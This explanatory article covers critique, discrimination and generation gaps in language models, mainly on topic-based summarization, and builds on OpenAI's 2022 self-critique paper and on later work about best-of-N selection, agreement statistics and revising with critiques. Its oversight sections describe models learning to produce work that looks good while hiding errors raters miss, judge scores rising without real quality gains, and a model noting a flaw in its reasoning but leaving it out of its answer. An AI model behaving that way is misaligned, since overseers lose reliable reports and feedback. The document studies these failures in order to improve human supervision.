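# Critique and discrimination gaps in summarization and other tasks where quality is a matter of judgement

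## What are critique and discrimination gaps, and which tasks have no answer key?

A language model can write a text, judge whether a text is good, and say what is wrong with it. A model may be better at one of these tasks than at another, and critique and discrimination gaps are the differences in how well it does them. Researchers study these gaps mainly because they matter for supervising AI. People who want to correct a model's output need someone, or another model, to find the faults and name them.

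*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, sets out the framework and includes an example that shows all three abilities. The task is to summarize the setting of a short story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. The story's last words identify him as Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, describes the king as good and active, and adds that the narrator is a child who has always wondered why he is so different. The one-sentence critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The repaired summary puts the kingdom in Minecraft and leaves the rest unchanged.

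Writing the summary is generation. Deciding whether it has any flaw is discrimination. An answer is critiqueable if a rater (a person who scores, compares or criticises outputs) would name some flaw in it. Writing the sentence about the video game is critique, and a critique is helpful if a rater accepts that it points to a real shortcoming. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all of these tasks together, so the model should have been able to point out in a critique any flaw it could detect when discriminating. Here, what a model "knows" is shorthand for what its yes-or-no judgements track.

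Suppose the generator, discriminator and critique abilities are scored on the same scale, as G, D and C. Each gap is named after two of these letters and equals the second score minus the first, so the GD gap is D minus G.

- GD gap = D − G. It is positive when the model judges answers better than it writes them.
- GC gap = C − G. It is positive when the model criticises answers better than it writes them.
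- CD gap = D − C. It is positive when the model can tell that answers are poor more reliably than it can say why.

With invented scores of 50 for G, 55 for C and 58 for D, the GD gap is 8, the GC gap is 5 and the CD gap is 3. The GD gap is always the sum of the other two. A judgement and a piece of writing can be put on the same scale by using the discriminator or the critiques to choose among several answers, then scoring the chosen answer.

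Later papers mostly call the GD gap the generation-verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected quality of the answer a model picks from several of its own drafts, minus the expected quality of a single draft. The sign convention is the same as for the GD gap.

### Which sign to expect

Saunders and colleagues expect the GD gap to be positive for many tasks, by analogy with the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that NP is larger. The size of the gap depends on the problem. For example, a hash function scrambles an input into a short code. Computing the code may be no harder than checking it, but finding an input that produces a given code can be extremely hard, while checking a proposed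 input takes one computation.

The analogy is looser for prose than for hashes, because nobody has a quick and reliable test for a good story. But writing still involves search. A writer has to find one good text among an enormous number of possible ones, as Motwani and colleagues point out, whereas a judge only has to rank the texts it is given. A counterargument is that a model that understood a flaw might have avoided it when writing.

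The GD gap also depends on how much a model has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four open families and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it on request. With enough further training the gap usually shrank away, so a GD gap on facts can be a stage in learning. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic gaps as a separate class, because people recognise great prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it, and no objective measurement exists to check their judgements against.

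The expected CD gap is also positive, because people can often judge correctly without being able to give reasons. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph does not show a dog. A discriminator can also score well by using evidence that no critique would mention. Saunders and colleagues suggest that theirs may have recognised individual human writers by their style and learned which of them tended to write flawed summaries. That would produce a positive CD gap even if the discriminator had not detected a specific flaw, so the gap is an imperfect measure of how often a model detects flaws that it omits from its critiques.

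The CD gap can also be negative, perhaps because writing out a criticism helps a model reach the right verdict. A negative gap could also arise if the people who label the discriminator's training data were all unaware of a common security hole. The discriminator would then learn to approve code that contains it, while a critique that describes the hole might still convince a programmer who had never thought of it.

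Intuitively, the GC gap could be positive or negative. Criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story, which makes C larger than G. But someone may know how to smile well for a photograph and be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false, which makes G larger than C. The GC gap equals the GD gap minus the CD gap, so it is positive only when the advantage of judging over writing is larger than the loss from putting the judgement into words.

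### Checkable tasks and judged-quality tasks

A checkable task has an answer key or a mechanical test. Addition is the simplest example. If a model adds 505579 and 900050 and gets 1505629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, not 5. Saunders and colleagues used addition and three other checkable tasks alongside summarization because a short program could determine whether an answer was right and whether a critique of it was valid.

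No such program exists for judged-quality tasks, such as writing summaries, stories or helpful replies to open questions. Someone's judgement is the only source of a score. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the same distinction for training. It counts a task as verifiable if one can measure its correctness against a definitive ground truth, and as non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity.

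A task's difficulty is separate from whether its answers can be checked. A long mathematical proof may take years to find and still be checkable line by line, while a two-line joke can't be checked at all. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses subjective disagreement to separate verifiable tasks from unverifiable ones. In fully verifiable tasks, the input alone determines the correct output, though computing it may be intractable. In ideally verifiable tasks, the input determines the correct output once some further information is available. In unverifiable tasks, disagreement between judges remains.

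Tasks where quality is a matter of judgement make up a large share of what people want from language models. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that open-ended generation, which includes advice, brainstorming and explanation as well as fiction, accounts for 56.4% of real use.

Many tasks, including summarization, mix the two kinds. A rating guide in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) separates faithfulness from informativeness. To rate faithfulness, a rater checks each claim against the source. To rate informativeness, the rater judges whether the summary captures the points that a knowledgeable reader would consider essential, and knowledgeable readers can disagree about which points those are. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may want its methods and statistics, while a family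 doctor may want its guidance for patients, so an accurate, fluent summary can meet the researcher's needs but not the doctor's.

Topic-based summarization narrows this freedom by asking for a summary of one aspect of a text. *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang, 2005) describes an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, in which summarizers received 25 to 50 newspaper articles and a question, such as what American tobacco companies had tried to do abroad in the early 1990s and how their parent companies had fared. The organisers added the question partly so that different people's summaries would agree more in content. They still expected summaries to differ, so they collected either four or nine human summaries for every topic to show the normal range.

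Saunders and colleagues built a version with more than 6,000 questions on over 2,000 short stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Their raters sorted flaws into coverage (something relevant is missing), accuracy (something is false), coherence (the writing is confusing) and other. Accuracy can largely be checked, but coverage is largely a matter of judgement. The Minecraft critique is about coverage. Anyone can check that the story names Minecraft, but raters have to judge whether a summary of the setting needs to mention it. A stricter rater could also fault the repaired answer, because the question was about the setting and most of the answer is about the king and the child.

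### Why the gaps matter for supervising AI

AI companies train their models partly on the judgements of human raters, who score or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards what the raters prefer. This works as long as raters notice what is wrong. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a plain-language companion to the paper by Saunders and colleagues, cites bugs in a large codebase and factual errors in a long essay as examples of flaws that people miss. A model trained on such judgements may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the errors its raters overlook. The problem of giving reliable feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate is called scalable oversight, and one proposed remedy is to have a model point out the flaws.

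A large positive CD gap weakens that remedy. Suppose the discriminator gives an essay a low score, and the supervisor asks why but gets a vague or wrong critique. The supervisor can then only trust the score or ignore it. If the critique had been that the third paragraph misquotes its source, the supervisor could have checked the source.

Saunders and colleagues consider why a supervisor should not simply trust the discriminator's score if the discriminator is the better judge. They reply that on tasks whose outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, developers will be tempted to train on substitutes for the real outcome, with little insight into how the resulting system behaves in new cases. A discriminator trained on flawed labels can come to favour misleading answers, and nobody can inspect its reasons. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers some support for this worry in writing tasks.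 It found that off-the-shelf AI judges gave expert human prose too little credit compared with fluent model prose, so training on their judgements would teach a model to write worse.

OpenAI describes the unsaid problems as ones that models "can't or don't articulate". The difference matters because training a model to report what is already in its working looks easier than training it to articulate a judgement it has not put into words. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gives an example in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was set a mathematics problem with contradictory figures for a length of yarn. The model noted the contradiction in its working but did not mention it in its answer. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests for recommendations that rest on a faulty premise, 6,625 of 31,172 responses followed this pattern. These results do not measure a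 CD gap, because the flaws are in the questions rather than in answers, but they do show models leaving out criticism that they had already put into words.

A negative GC gap causes a different problem. Suppose a model sometimes writes an excellent essay and sometimes a fluent but empty one, and its critiques can't explain what is wrong with the empty one. Raters who rely on those critiques will score the two alike, so training then won't favor the excellent essay. Worse, training will reward any essay that draws no accepted criticism, and over time this selects for faults that are hard to explain. Saunders and colleagues call this argument highly speculative, but conclude from it that developers should train critique until it is at least as good as generation.

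The last step of the argument, in which a score rises while quality does not, is usually called over-optimization and has been easy to produce with other kinds of judge. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write fiction against a fixed checklist of criteria, the judge's score rose almost to its maximum, but the model's stories were not consistently better than those of the model it started from. The judge gave scores without critiques, so the experiment doesn't show whether a positive GC gap would have prevented the failure.

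### Raters, AI judges and agreement

Human raters are slow and expensive, and two kinds of model now do much of their work. An AI judge is a language model that receives instructions like a rater's and returns a score or picks the better of two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way of evaluating language models. A reward model learns to predict raters' preferences and expresses them as a score that training can increase. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's technical report, describes using rule-based programs to check code and logic, and a reward model for tasks without a verifier. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference and estimates how likely the answer is to win.

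Whether to trust such a judge usually comes down to how often it agrees with people. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 of the time and on "normal"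 0.70 × 0.55 of the time, or 52% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others. If people accept 95% of a set of summaries, a judge that accepts every summary without reading it reaches 95% agreement and a kappa of 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes a less extreme real case, a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Raw percentages from different studies are also hard to compare because chance alone produces more agreement when there are fewer categories, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. That paper prefers Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two raters and graded scales.

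Neither measure shows that a verdict is right, since two raters with the same blind spot will agree closely even when both are wrong. There is also no fixed kappa that counts as good enough. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows the common practice of calculating the same statistic between pairs of human experts, and calls an AI judge reliable if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

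## How can a gap be computed when quality is only a judgement?

To put the three abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues have the model write several answers to the same question. They use the discriminator to choose one answer, use the critiques to choose one separately, and ask human raters how good the chosen answers are.

This way of choosing is called best-of-N sampling. It means drawing N answers and keeping the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), which is about what happens to a measure when people optimise for it, says best-of-N is perhaps the simplest way to optimise a score and is easy to analyse mathematically. It can also compete with more complex methods. OpenAI got better results with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, by picking the best of 64 answers than by using reinforcement learning, perhaps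 partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites.

### From several drafts to three scores

For topic-based summaries, the procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes N summaries of the same passage on the same topic. Saunders and colleagues used N = 2 for their main results.
2. G is the average quality of a single summary, with no selection.
3. The discriminator gives each summary a critiqueability score. This is the probability it puts on "yes" when asked whether the summary has a flaw, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". D is the average quality of the summaries with the lowest scores.
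4. The model writes one critique of each summary. A rater decides whether the critique is helpful and, if so, how severe the flaw is. C is the average quality of the summaries with the least severe critiques, and a critique that the rater rejects counts as the least severe of all.

In the last step the model has to criticise even a perfect summary, because its prompt already contains a "yes" to the question of whether there is anything to criticise. The severity grades are minor, medium, major and critical, and each is meant to be about twice as bad as the one before.

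Suppose the two drafts are the Minecraft summaries, one that leaves out the video game and one that mentions it. The discriminator assigns a higher probability of a flaw to the draft without the game, so it picks the better draft. If the model's critique of the poorer draft is that it should mention the game, the rater accepts it, and the critiques lead to the same choice. If the critique is instead that the word "active" is vague, the rater rejects both it and the forced critique of the better draft. The critiques then give no reason to prefer either draft, so the choice is random. If this happens often enough, C falls below D and the CD gap is positive.

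Under these definitions, the GD and GC gaps can be negative only if choosing answers with the discriminator or the critiques works worse than choosing at random, for instance because the generator has learned to exploit them. The person who smiles well but can't explain a false smile would have a best-of-N GC gap of about zero rather than a negative one, because choosing with useless explanations is like choosing at random. A positive GC gap therefore shows that critiques help people choose between answers, but not that the model criticises as well as it writes.

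Saunders and colleagues see the GC gap as a way to test critiques as a training signal without running the training. If choosing answers by critique doesn't improve them, training a model against those critiques is unlikely to either. The GD gap tests the discriminator's signal in the same way.

### Why not simply measure accuracy?

The more obvious measure, how often the discriminator's yes or no matches a rater's, depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. Raters found no flaw in fewer than 15% of answers from the weakest models that Saunders and colleagues tested, but in over 30% of answers from the strongest. A discriminator that called every answer flawed would therefore be more than 85% accurate on the weakest models and less than 70% accurate on the strongest. Real discriminators have a milder version of this problem, because a cut-off between yes and no that suits one model's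 answers may not suit another's. Best-of-N needs no cut-off, because only the order of the answers matters.

Accuracy also combines two skills. A judge can do well by recognising that some questions are hard and usually get poor answers, even if it can't tell a good answer to a hard question from a bad one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect using 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each question. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer out of 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between questions. Those differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

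Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible benefit of selection the judge delivered:

recovery = (quality of chosen answer − quality of random answer) / (quality of best answer − quality of random answer)

The judge's recovery was 21%. The four answers came from several models and prompts, whereas Saunders and colleagues compare drafts by one model, which are probably harder to tell apart. In a pilot on only 24 questions with drafts from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%.

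The judge had trouble partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so it gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same question. On a separate set of pairs, asking it directly which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than plain scores in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget.

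Ties may affect the CD gap too. The discriminator's score is a probability, so two summaries will seldom get exactly the same score. Ties are more likely in the rater's verdict on a critique, which has only five possible values (rejection and four grades of severity). Some of a measured CD gap could therefore come from the coarse scale rather than from anything the model failed to put into words.

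Best-of-N also has the advantage that everyone chooses from the same pool. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method, in which G is the score of a random pick from the model's own answers and D is the score of the model's pick from the same answers. G and D therefore have the same highest and lowest possible scores. Testing whether a model can find a known correct answer among distractors gives only weak evidence of whether it can improve on its own work, because the correct answer may be one that the model would never have written.

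Details of the set-up can still bias the result. Jiang and colleagues show the model all its answers at once and ask for the number of the best one. When the model replies with something other than a number, they give it the score of its worst answer. This scoring treats a failure to follow the format as a failure to discriminate, though such replies occurred less than 5% of the time in most of their experiments.

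### Scoring the chosen answer

Saunders and colleagues use three measures of quality. The first is a mark from 1 to 7 given by raters, where 7 means perfect. The second is the share of answers in which raters find nothing to criticise. This share is easy to interpret but crude, because an answer that improves from five flaws to one still counts as flawed. The third is win rate, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against an answer from a fixed source, with a tie counted as half a win.

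If that source is the model's own generator, G is always 0.5, because an unselected answer has an even chance against another from the same model. This makes it easier to compare small models with large ones. The highest possible win rate is also known in advance. Suppose a perfect selector finds the best of N answers, and a rater compares it with one drawn at random from the same N. With probability 1/N the random draw is the chosen answer itself, which makes a tie worth half a point. Otherwise the chosen answer wins. The ceiling is therefore:

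(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N)

The ceiling is 0.75 for two answers, 0.875 for four and about 0.94 for eight.

Real selectors make mistakes. Let p be the probability that a selector picks the better of two answers. Half the time the random opponent is the chosen answer itself, which contributes ½ × ½. The other half of the time it is the rejected answer, and the chosen one wins with probability p. So:

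win rate = 0.25 + 0.5p

Suppose a discriminator picks the better summary 80% of the time and critiques lead to the better summary 70% of the time. D is then 0.65 and C is 0.60, against 0.50 for G and a ceiling of 0.75. The GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 5. The CD gap is half the 10-point difference in accuracy because half of the comparisons compare an answer with itself. The discriminator recovers 60% of the possible gain and the critiques recover 40%.

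Ties between different answers lower the ceiling further. If raters call a share t of such pairs equal, the ceiling for two answers is 0.75 − 0.25t, which is 0.70 when t is 0.2.

The ceiling on the win rate also depends on the opponent. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse the case where the opponent is a fresh answer from outside the N. Each of the N + 1 answers is then equally likely to be the best, and the selector chooses from N of them, so the ceiling is N/(N + 1), or two thirds for N = 2. A win rate of 0.65 would be 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling with a fresh opponent, but only 60% of the way when the opponent comes from the pair the selector chose from. Win rates from different papers are hard to compare unless both papers state where the opponent came from.

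On a checkable task, where every answer is right or wrong, win rate and accuracy carry the same information:

win rate = (1 + accuracy of chosen answers − accuracy of generator) / 2

If selection raises accuracy in addition from 60% to 70%, the win rate is 0.55. With two answers to choose from, the win rate can't exceed 0.625, because selection helps only when exactly one answer is right, which happens at most half the time. Summaries have more than two grades of quality, so their maximum win rate is higher. A 5-point gap is therefore a larger share of the maximum possible gap in addition than in summarization.

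The room for improvement also depends on how good the generator already is. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the gap as the quality of a model's answers after it has filtered them minus their quality before. They point out that a generator with 99% accuracy can't gain more than one percentage point, and that its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Their relative gap corrects for this by dividing the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. An improvement from 90% to 95% then counts as 0.5, and one from 50% to 55% as 0.1.

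Papers also differ in which gap they mean. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "generation-verification gap" to mean how far the selector falls short of perfect selection. This is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct, minus the share for which the selector picks a correct one. A better selector makes this gap smaller and the GD gap larger. In the example above, the GD gap is 15 points and this gap is 10.

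### The rater's contribution to C

The discriminator's judgements are used as they are, but a rater checks the critiques and throws out the bad ones. Suppose the model can't tell whether the date in either of two summaries is right, and writes "the date is wrong" about both. The rater looks at the passage, accepts the critique of one summary and rejects the other. The rater's verdicts now show which summary is better, although the model could not tell the two apart. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a bit of search against ground truth that is available to the critiques (C) but not to the discriminator (D). It can push the CD gap below zero even when the model has no knowledge that its discriminator lacks.

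They expect the advantage to shrink as models grow, because checking a critique is much easier than finding one, and a large model should learn to predict the rater's verdict. They also suspect that the advantage caused the negative CD gaps on some of their checkable tasks, where a program replaced the rater, but they did not test this.

Whether to remove the advantage depends on what the gap is for. One should exclude the rater when measuring how much a model detects but leaves unsaid, and keep the rater when measuring how well a person can supervise a model with the help of critiques, because that person will be checking critiques too.

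Other features of the definition can lower C. The model gets one critique per answer and may use it on a trivial slip in a summary that also has a serious error. Raters may mistake a misleading critique of a good answer for a sound critique of a poor one. Saunders and colleagues chose their definition partly because it was convenient to measure. They define four variants, several of which use the model's helpfulness score, the probability the model assigns to a critique being valid and helpful.

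| Version | Critiques written per answer | What determines how poor the answer is | Critiques a rater checks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | The rater's verdict on validity and severity | 1 |
| C_m | 1 | The model's helpfulness score for the critique | 0 |
| C_8 | 8 | The rater's verdict on the critique with the highest helpfulness score | 1 |
| C_h8 | 8 | The rater's verdict on the most severe valid critique | 8 |
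| C_m8 | 8 | The highest helpfulness score among the critiques | 0 |

C_m removes the search advantage because both it and D rely on the model alone. But it uses the model's confidence that a critique is helpful, which doesn't measure how severe the flaw is. In one published sample, the critique that "principals" should be "principles" has a helpfulness score of 0.73. Another sample is a one-sentence summary of a story about a world with an eighth day, and the critique that it should mention that not everyone lives in all eight days scores 0.79. C_m would therefore treat a spelling mistake and a missing piece of the plot as nearly equal flaws. Saunders and colleagues would have preferred a model trained to predict severity, but they had not trained one.

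C_8 gives the model a better chance to find the important flaw without giving the rater more work. C_h8 helps the critiques most, but it also enlarges the search advantage by giving the model eight guesses for the rater to check. C_h8 is therefore a demanding test of a positive CD gap. If the discriminator still chooses better than a rater with eight critiques, the model is failing to explain itself even with the rater's help. C_m8 leaves the rater out again and resembles simple forms of debate, a proposed training method in which an answer counts as good if another model can't produce an acceptable objection to it.

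### Flaws that raters miss

Every version of the calculation relies on someone's judgement of the chosen answer, so the gaps are only as reliable as that judgement. Motwani and colleagues take the quality scores from a stronger AI judge instead of a person, so their gap depends on how well that judge rates answers.

Occasional carelessness is the lesser problem, because random mistakes mostly pull the gaps towards zero. Saunders and colleagues worry more about flaws that raters systematically miss. Suppose one summary is fluent but gets a date wrong, another is plain but correct, and raters never check dates. They give the fluent summary the higher mark, so a discriminator that detects the error and picks the plain summary is scored as having chosen the worse one. A critique that points out the wrong date might persuade a rater who checks it, but choosing the plain summary still earns no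 credit if the raters who score the final answer haven't seen the critique. G is also too high, because it includes marks for fluent summaries with wrong dates. Since none of the three scores accounts for the flaw, the gaps between them don't either.

Training makes this harder to detect. The discriminator learned from the same kind of labels that raters later use to score its choices, so it may also have learned to overlook dates. It would then get a high D for overlooking the same errors as the raters.

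Such blind spots probably exist. The raters in the OpenAI project found many more flaws in summaries once they could see the model's critiques, so their unaided marks had been too generous. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI answers, evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and missed factual errors. Even when evaluators all gave an answer the same mark, their reasons could differ. Some said it was out of date, others that it was incomplete or did not address the topic.

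For checkable tasks, a program can supply the standard. For other tasks, Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately creating a difference in knowledge. More knowledgeable people judge the answers, and their verdicts count as correct. People with less knowledge or less time judge the same answers with the help of critiques. The experiment can reveal flaws that ordinary raters miss but critiques could have shown them, as long as the more knowledgeable group notices those flaws.

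## What did the measurements on topic-based summaries find?

Saunders and colleagues published the first measurement of these gaps in June 2022. They found that their models were better at identifying which of their own summaries were poor than at explaining why, and that this critique-discrimination (CD) gap was about as large in strong models as in weak ones. They used GPT-3-style models, which were far weaker than those of 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the full measurement on summaries since.

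The researchers hired contractors to write the questions and the first summaries. Each passage got between one and eight questions, usually including one on a topic the passage did not cover, so the right answer was empty. A model trained on these summaries then wrote new ones, which the contractors criticised and improved. A model trained on that work wrote critiques, and the contractors marked the helpful ones. The final training data contained about 6,200 summaries, 31,000 yes-or-no labels for whether an answer had a flaw, 15,000 critiques, 14,000 improved answers and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful.

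Five models learned all these tasks together by imitation, that is, by learning to predict what the contractors had written. The models had first been trained on different bodies of general text, so their sizes were not directly comparable. Saunders and colleagues therefore ranked them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the contractors' text. In what follows, a "larger" model is one with a lower loss.

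### Self-critique improved with scale

Larger models' critiques of their own summaries were more often helpful, even though a model's answers become harder to criticise as it improves, because they have fewer and subtler faults. This held both for all summaries and for only those in which raters had found a flaw themselves. Pairing every critic model with every writer model showed separately that larger models wrote better critiques and that their summaries were harder to criticise.

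Raters also accepted the best model's critiques more often than those of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in general. Critiques written by people were still clearly better.

OpenAI summarised these results by saying that scale improves critique-writing more than summary-writing. This claim is based on how often raters accepted a critique, and they accepted even trivial ones, such as spelling corrections. The training data also contained more critiques of larger models' answers, though Saunders and colleagues think this mattered little. They saw no strong reason to believe that the trend is fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

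The trend does not hold for every task. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models and found that self-critique improved with size on grade-school mathematics but was poor at every size on two other tasks. One of them was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that answers wrongly because it has learned a misconception will probably rely on the same misconception when it checks the answer.

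### Critiques and revisions

If a critique identifies a real flaw, it should help a model revise. Saunders and colleagues compared two kinds of revision. In direct refinement, the model sees its summary and rewrites it. In conditional refinement, it also sees one of its own critiques. The researchers kept the new version only if the discriminator rated it less likely to contain a flaw, so the original summary could be left unchanged.

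Both direct and conditional refinement beat the original summary when the model was large, but made little or no difference when it was small. Without the option to keep the original, small models were exceptionally bad at using critiques. For large models, conditional refinement appeared to beat direct refinement only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score.

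Writing several critiques takes computation that the model could use in other ways. Writing eight new summaries and letting the discriminator choose one did about as well as revising with the best critique. Revising the summary eight times without any critique and letting the discriminator choose looked better still. Critiques may therefore not be worth the computation when a model is improving its own summaries. Saunders and colleagues were mildly surprised that revisions did so well against new summaries, because a new summary doesn't inherit the faults of a poor first draft. The comparison matters less for supervision, since a person can check a critique but learns little from a revision alone.

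Later experiments also found that revising with a critique does not always work better than revising without one. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to compare revised summaries with first drafts. GPT-4 chose summaries revised without a critique over the first drafts 77.6% of the time, with a tie counted as half. With critiques from five existing critic models, the figure ranged from 63.4% to 85.6%, and only two of the five critics led to a higher figure than revising without a critique.

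Yu and colleagues then trained the critics, rewarding each critique by the share of resulting revisions that an AI judge preferred to the original. After this training, four of the five beat direct revision, and the best reached 89.6%. Training the same critics instead to write critiques that the judge preferred gave figures 3 to 7 points lower for all five, which suggests that a critique can look good to a judge without being much use to a writer.

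In the 2022 experiment, one model did all the writing, criticising and revising, so the small models could have failed at criticising, at revising or at both. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the writer, the critic and the reviser separately in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They used 500 news articles and scored each summary by the share of the reference summary's points that it covered. The score varied by only 8 points across critics from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but by 23.4 points across revisers of the same sizes. Revising with a critique from even the smallest critic scored about 5 points higher than revising without one.

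Yang and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the reviser had damaged correct parts of the answer while trying to follow a critique that was not misleading. OpenAI's small models may likewise have struggled more with revising than with critiquing. The 5-point gain may not carry over to other qualities, because a measure that counts covered points favours critiques that ask for more content.

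When people compare revised summaries with first drafts, the improvement they see is mostly in coverage. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, had models score summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities, explain the scores and revise any summary that scored below 4 on at least one quality. Human evaluators preferred the final version in 89% of comparisons overall and 97% on coverage, but only 62% on accuracy and 46% on clarity. *ReFeed* (2025) found a similar trade-off, in which revising a summary to improve one quality made another worse.

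The 89% is weaker evidence for critiques than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues compared the final summaries only with first drafts. A plain instruction to improve the summary might have worked as well. They also report gains of up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage, but only for summaries selected for their low scores, and new drafts of those would probably have scored higher too. Across all summaries, the AI scores rose by at most 0.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the human preferences, unless the evaluators saw unusually weak first drafts or the five-point scale didn't capture improvements that people could see.

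News articles are also a fairly easy case. *RefineBench* (2025) found that the frontier models of the time could not effectively improve their own answers to difficult free-form questions without help.

### The three gaps

The main results come from choosing between two summaries per question. Saunders and colleagues reported the sizes of the gaps only in graphs, with error bars of one standard error on each side.

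The GD and GC gaps were both positive, so choosing with the discriminator or with critiques worked better than choosing at random. The discriminator also worked better than critiques, so the CD gap was positive too. The GD and GC gaps may have grown slightly with scale, which would mean that both the discriminator and critiques improved as models grew. The CD gap showed no trend, so critiques did not catch up with the discriminator.

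The researchers also let the model write more than two summaries, to test the limits of each method. With the discriminator, larger models seemed to benefit slightly more from having extra summaries to choose from. With critiques, choosing from four summaries was consistently better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four.

Some levelling off is expected, because raters reject many critiques, and all the summaries whose critiques they reject tie for best. Ties alone would not cause a decline, though. A real decline would suggest that the method had begun to favour summaries whose faults the critic could not name, which is the over-optimization that Saunders and colleagues warn about. The data are too noisy to show whether a decline occurred.

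On checkable tasks, where a program replaced the raters, the sign of the CD gap depended on the task.

| Task | What the model has to produce | What a valid critique names | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A summary of one aspect of a text | Any flaw that a rater accepts | Positive |
| 3-SAT | True or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy | Positive |
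| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE | Answers to several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Negative |

RACE shows how critiques can outperform the discriminator. The model only has to pick the answer that looks most doubtful and propose another, and the program discards the proposal if it is wrong. The discriminator has the harder task of deciding whether any answer is wrong. Critiques on RACE chose almost as well as a perfect selector. But the program also discarded wrong proposals on 3-SAT, and the discriminator still did better there, so a reliable checker does not guarantee a negative gap.

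As models grew, the CD gap may have decreased on most of the checkable tasks and increased on RACE. These trends are not directly comparable with the flat trend for summaries, because the five summarization models all trained on the same data. For the checkable tasks, each model trained on a different set of examples, built partly from its own kind of answers.

### More critiques, and critiques without a rater

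One published sample shows that whether a summary counts as flawed can depend on which critique the model writes. The question is what a text reports about measures against the coronavirus. The summary is about Los Angeles and ends with an irrelevant sentence on hate crimes. The discriminator gave it a critiqueability score of 0.88, meaning that it rated a flaw as very likely. The model wrote eight critiques, and the rater accepted six, including one about the irrelevant last sentence. One of the two rejected critiques was "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which doesn't identify what is inaccurate. If the model had written only that critique, the summary would have counted as having no flaw.

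Summaries chosen using critiques were better when the model wrote eight critiques instead of one and a rater judged only the one with the highest helpfulness score (C_8). They were better still when the rater judged all eight (C_h8), but not as good as those the discriminator chose. The chance of getting a poor critique when the model writes only one therefore explains part of the CD gap on summaries, but apparently not all of it.

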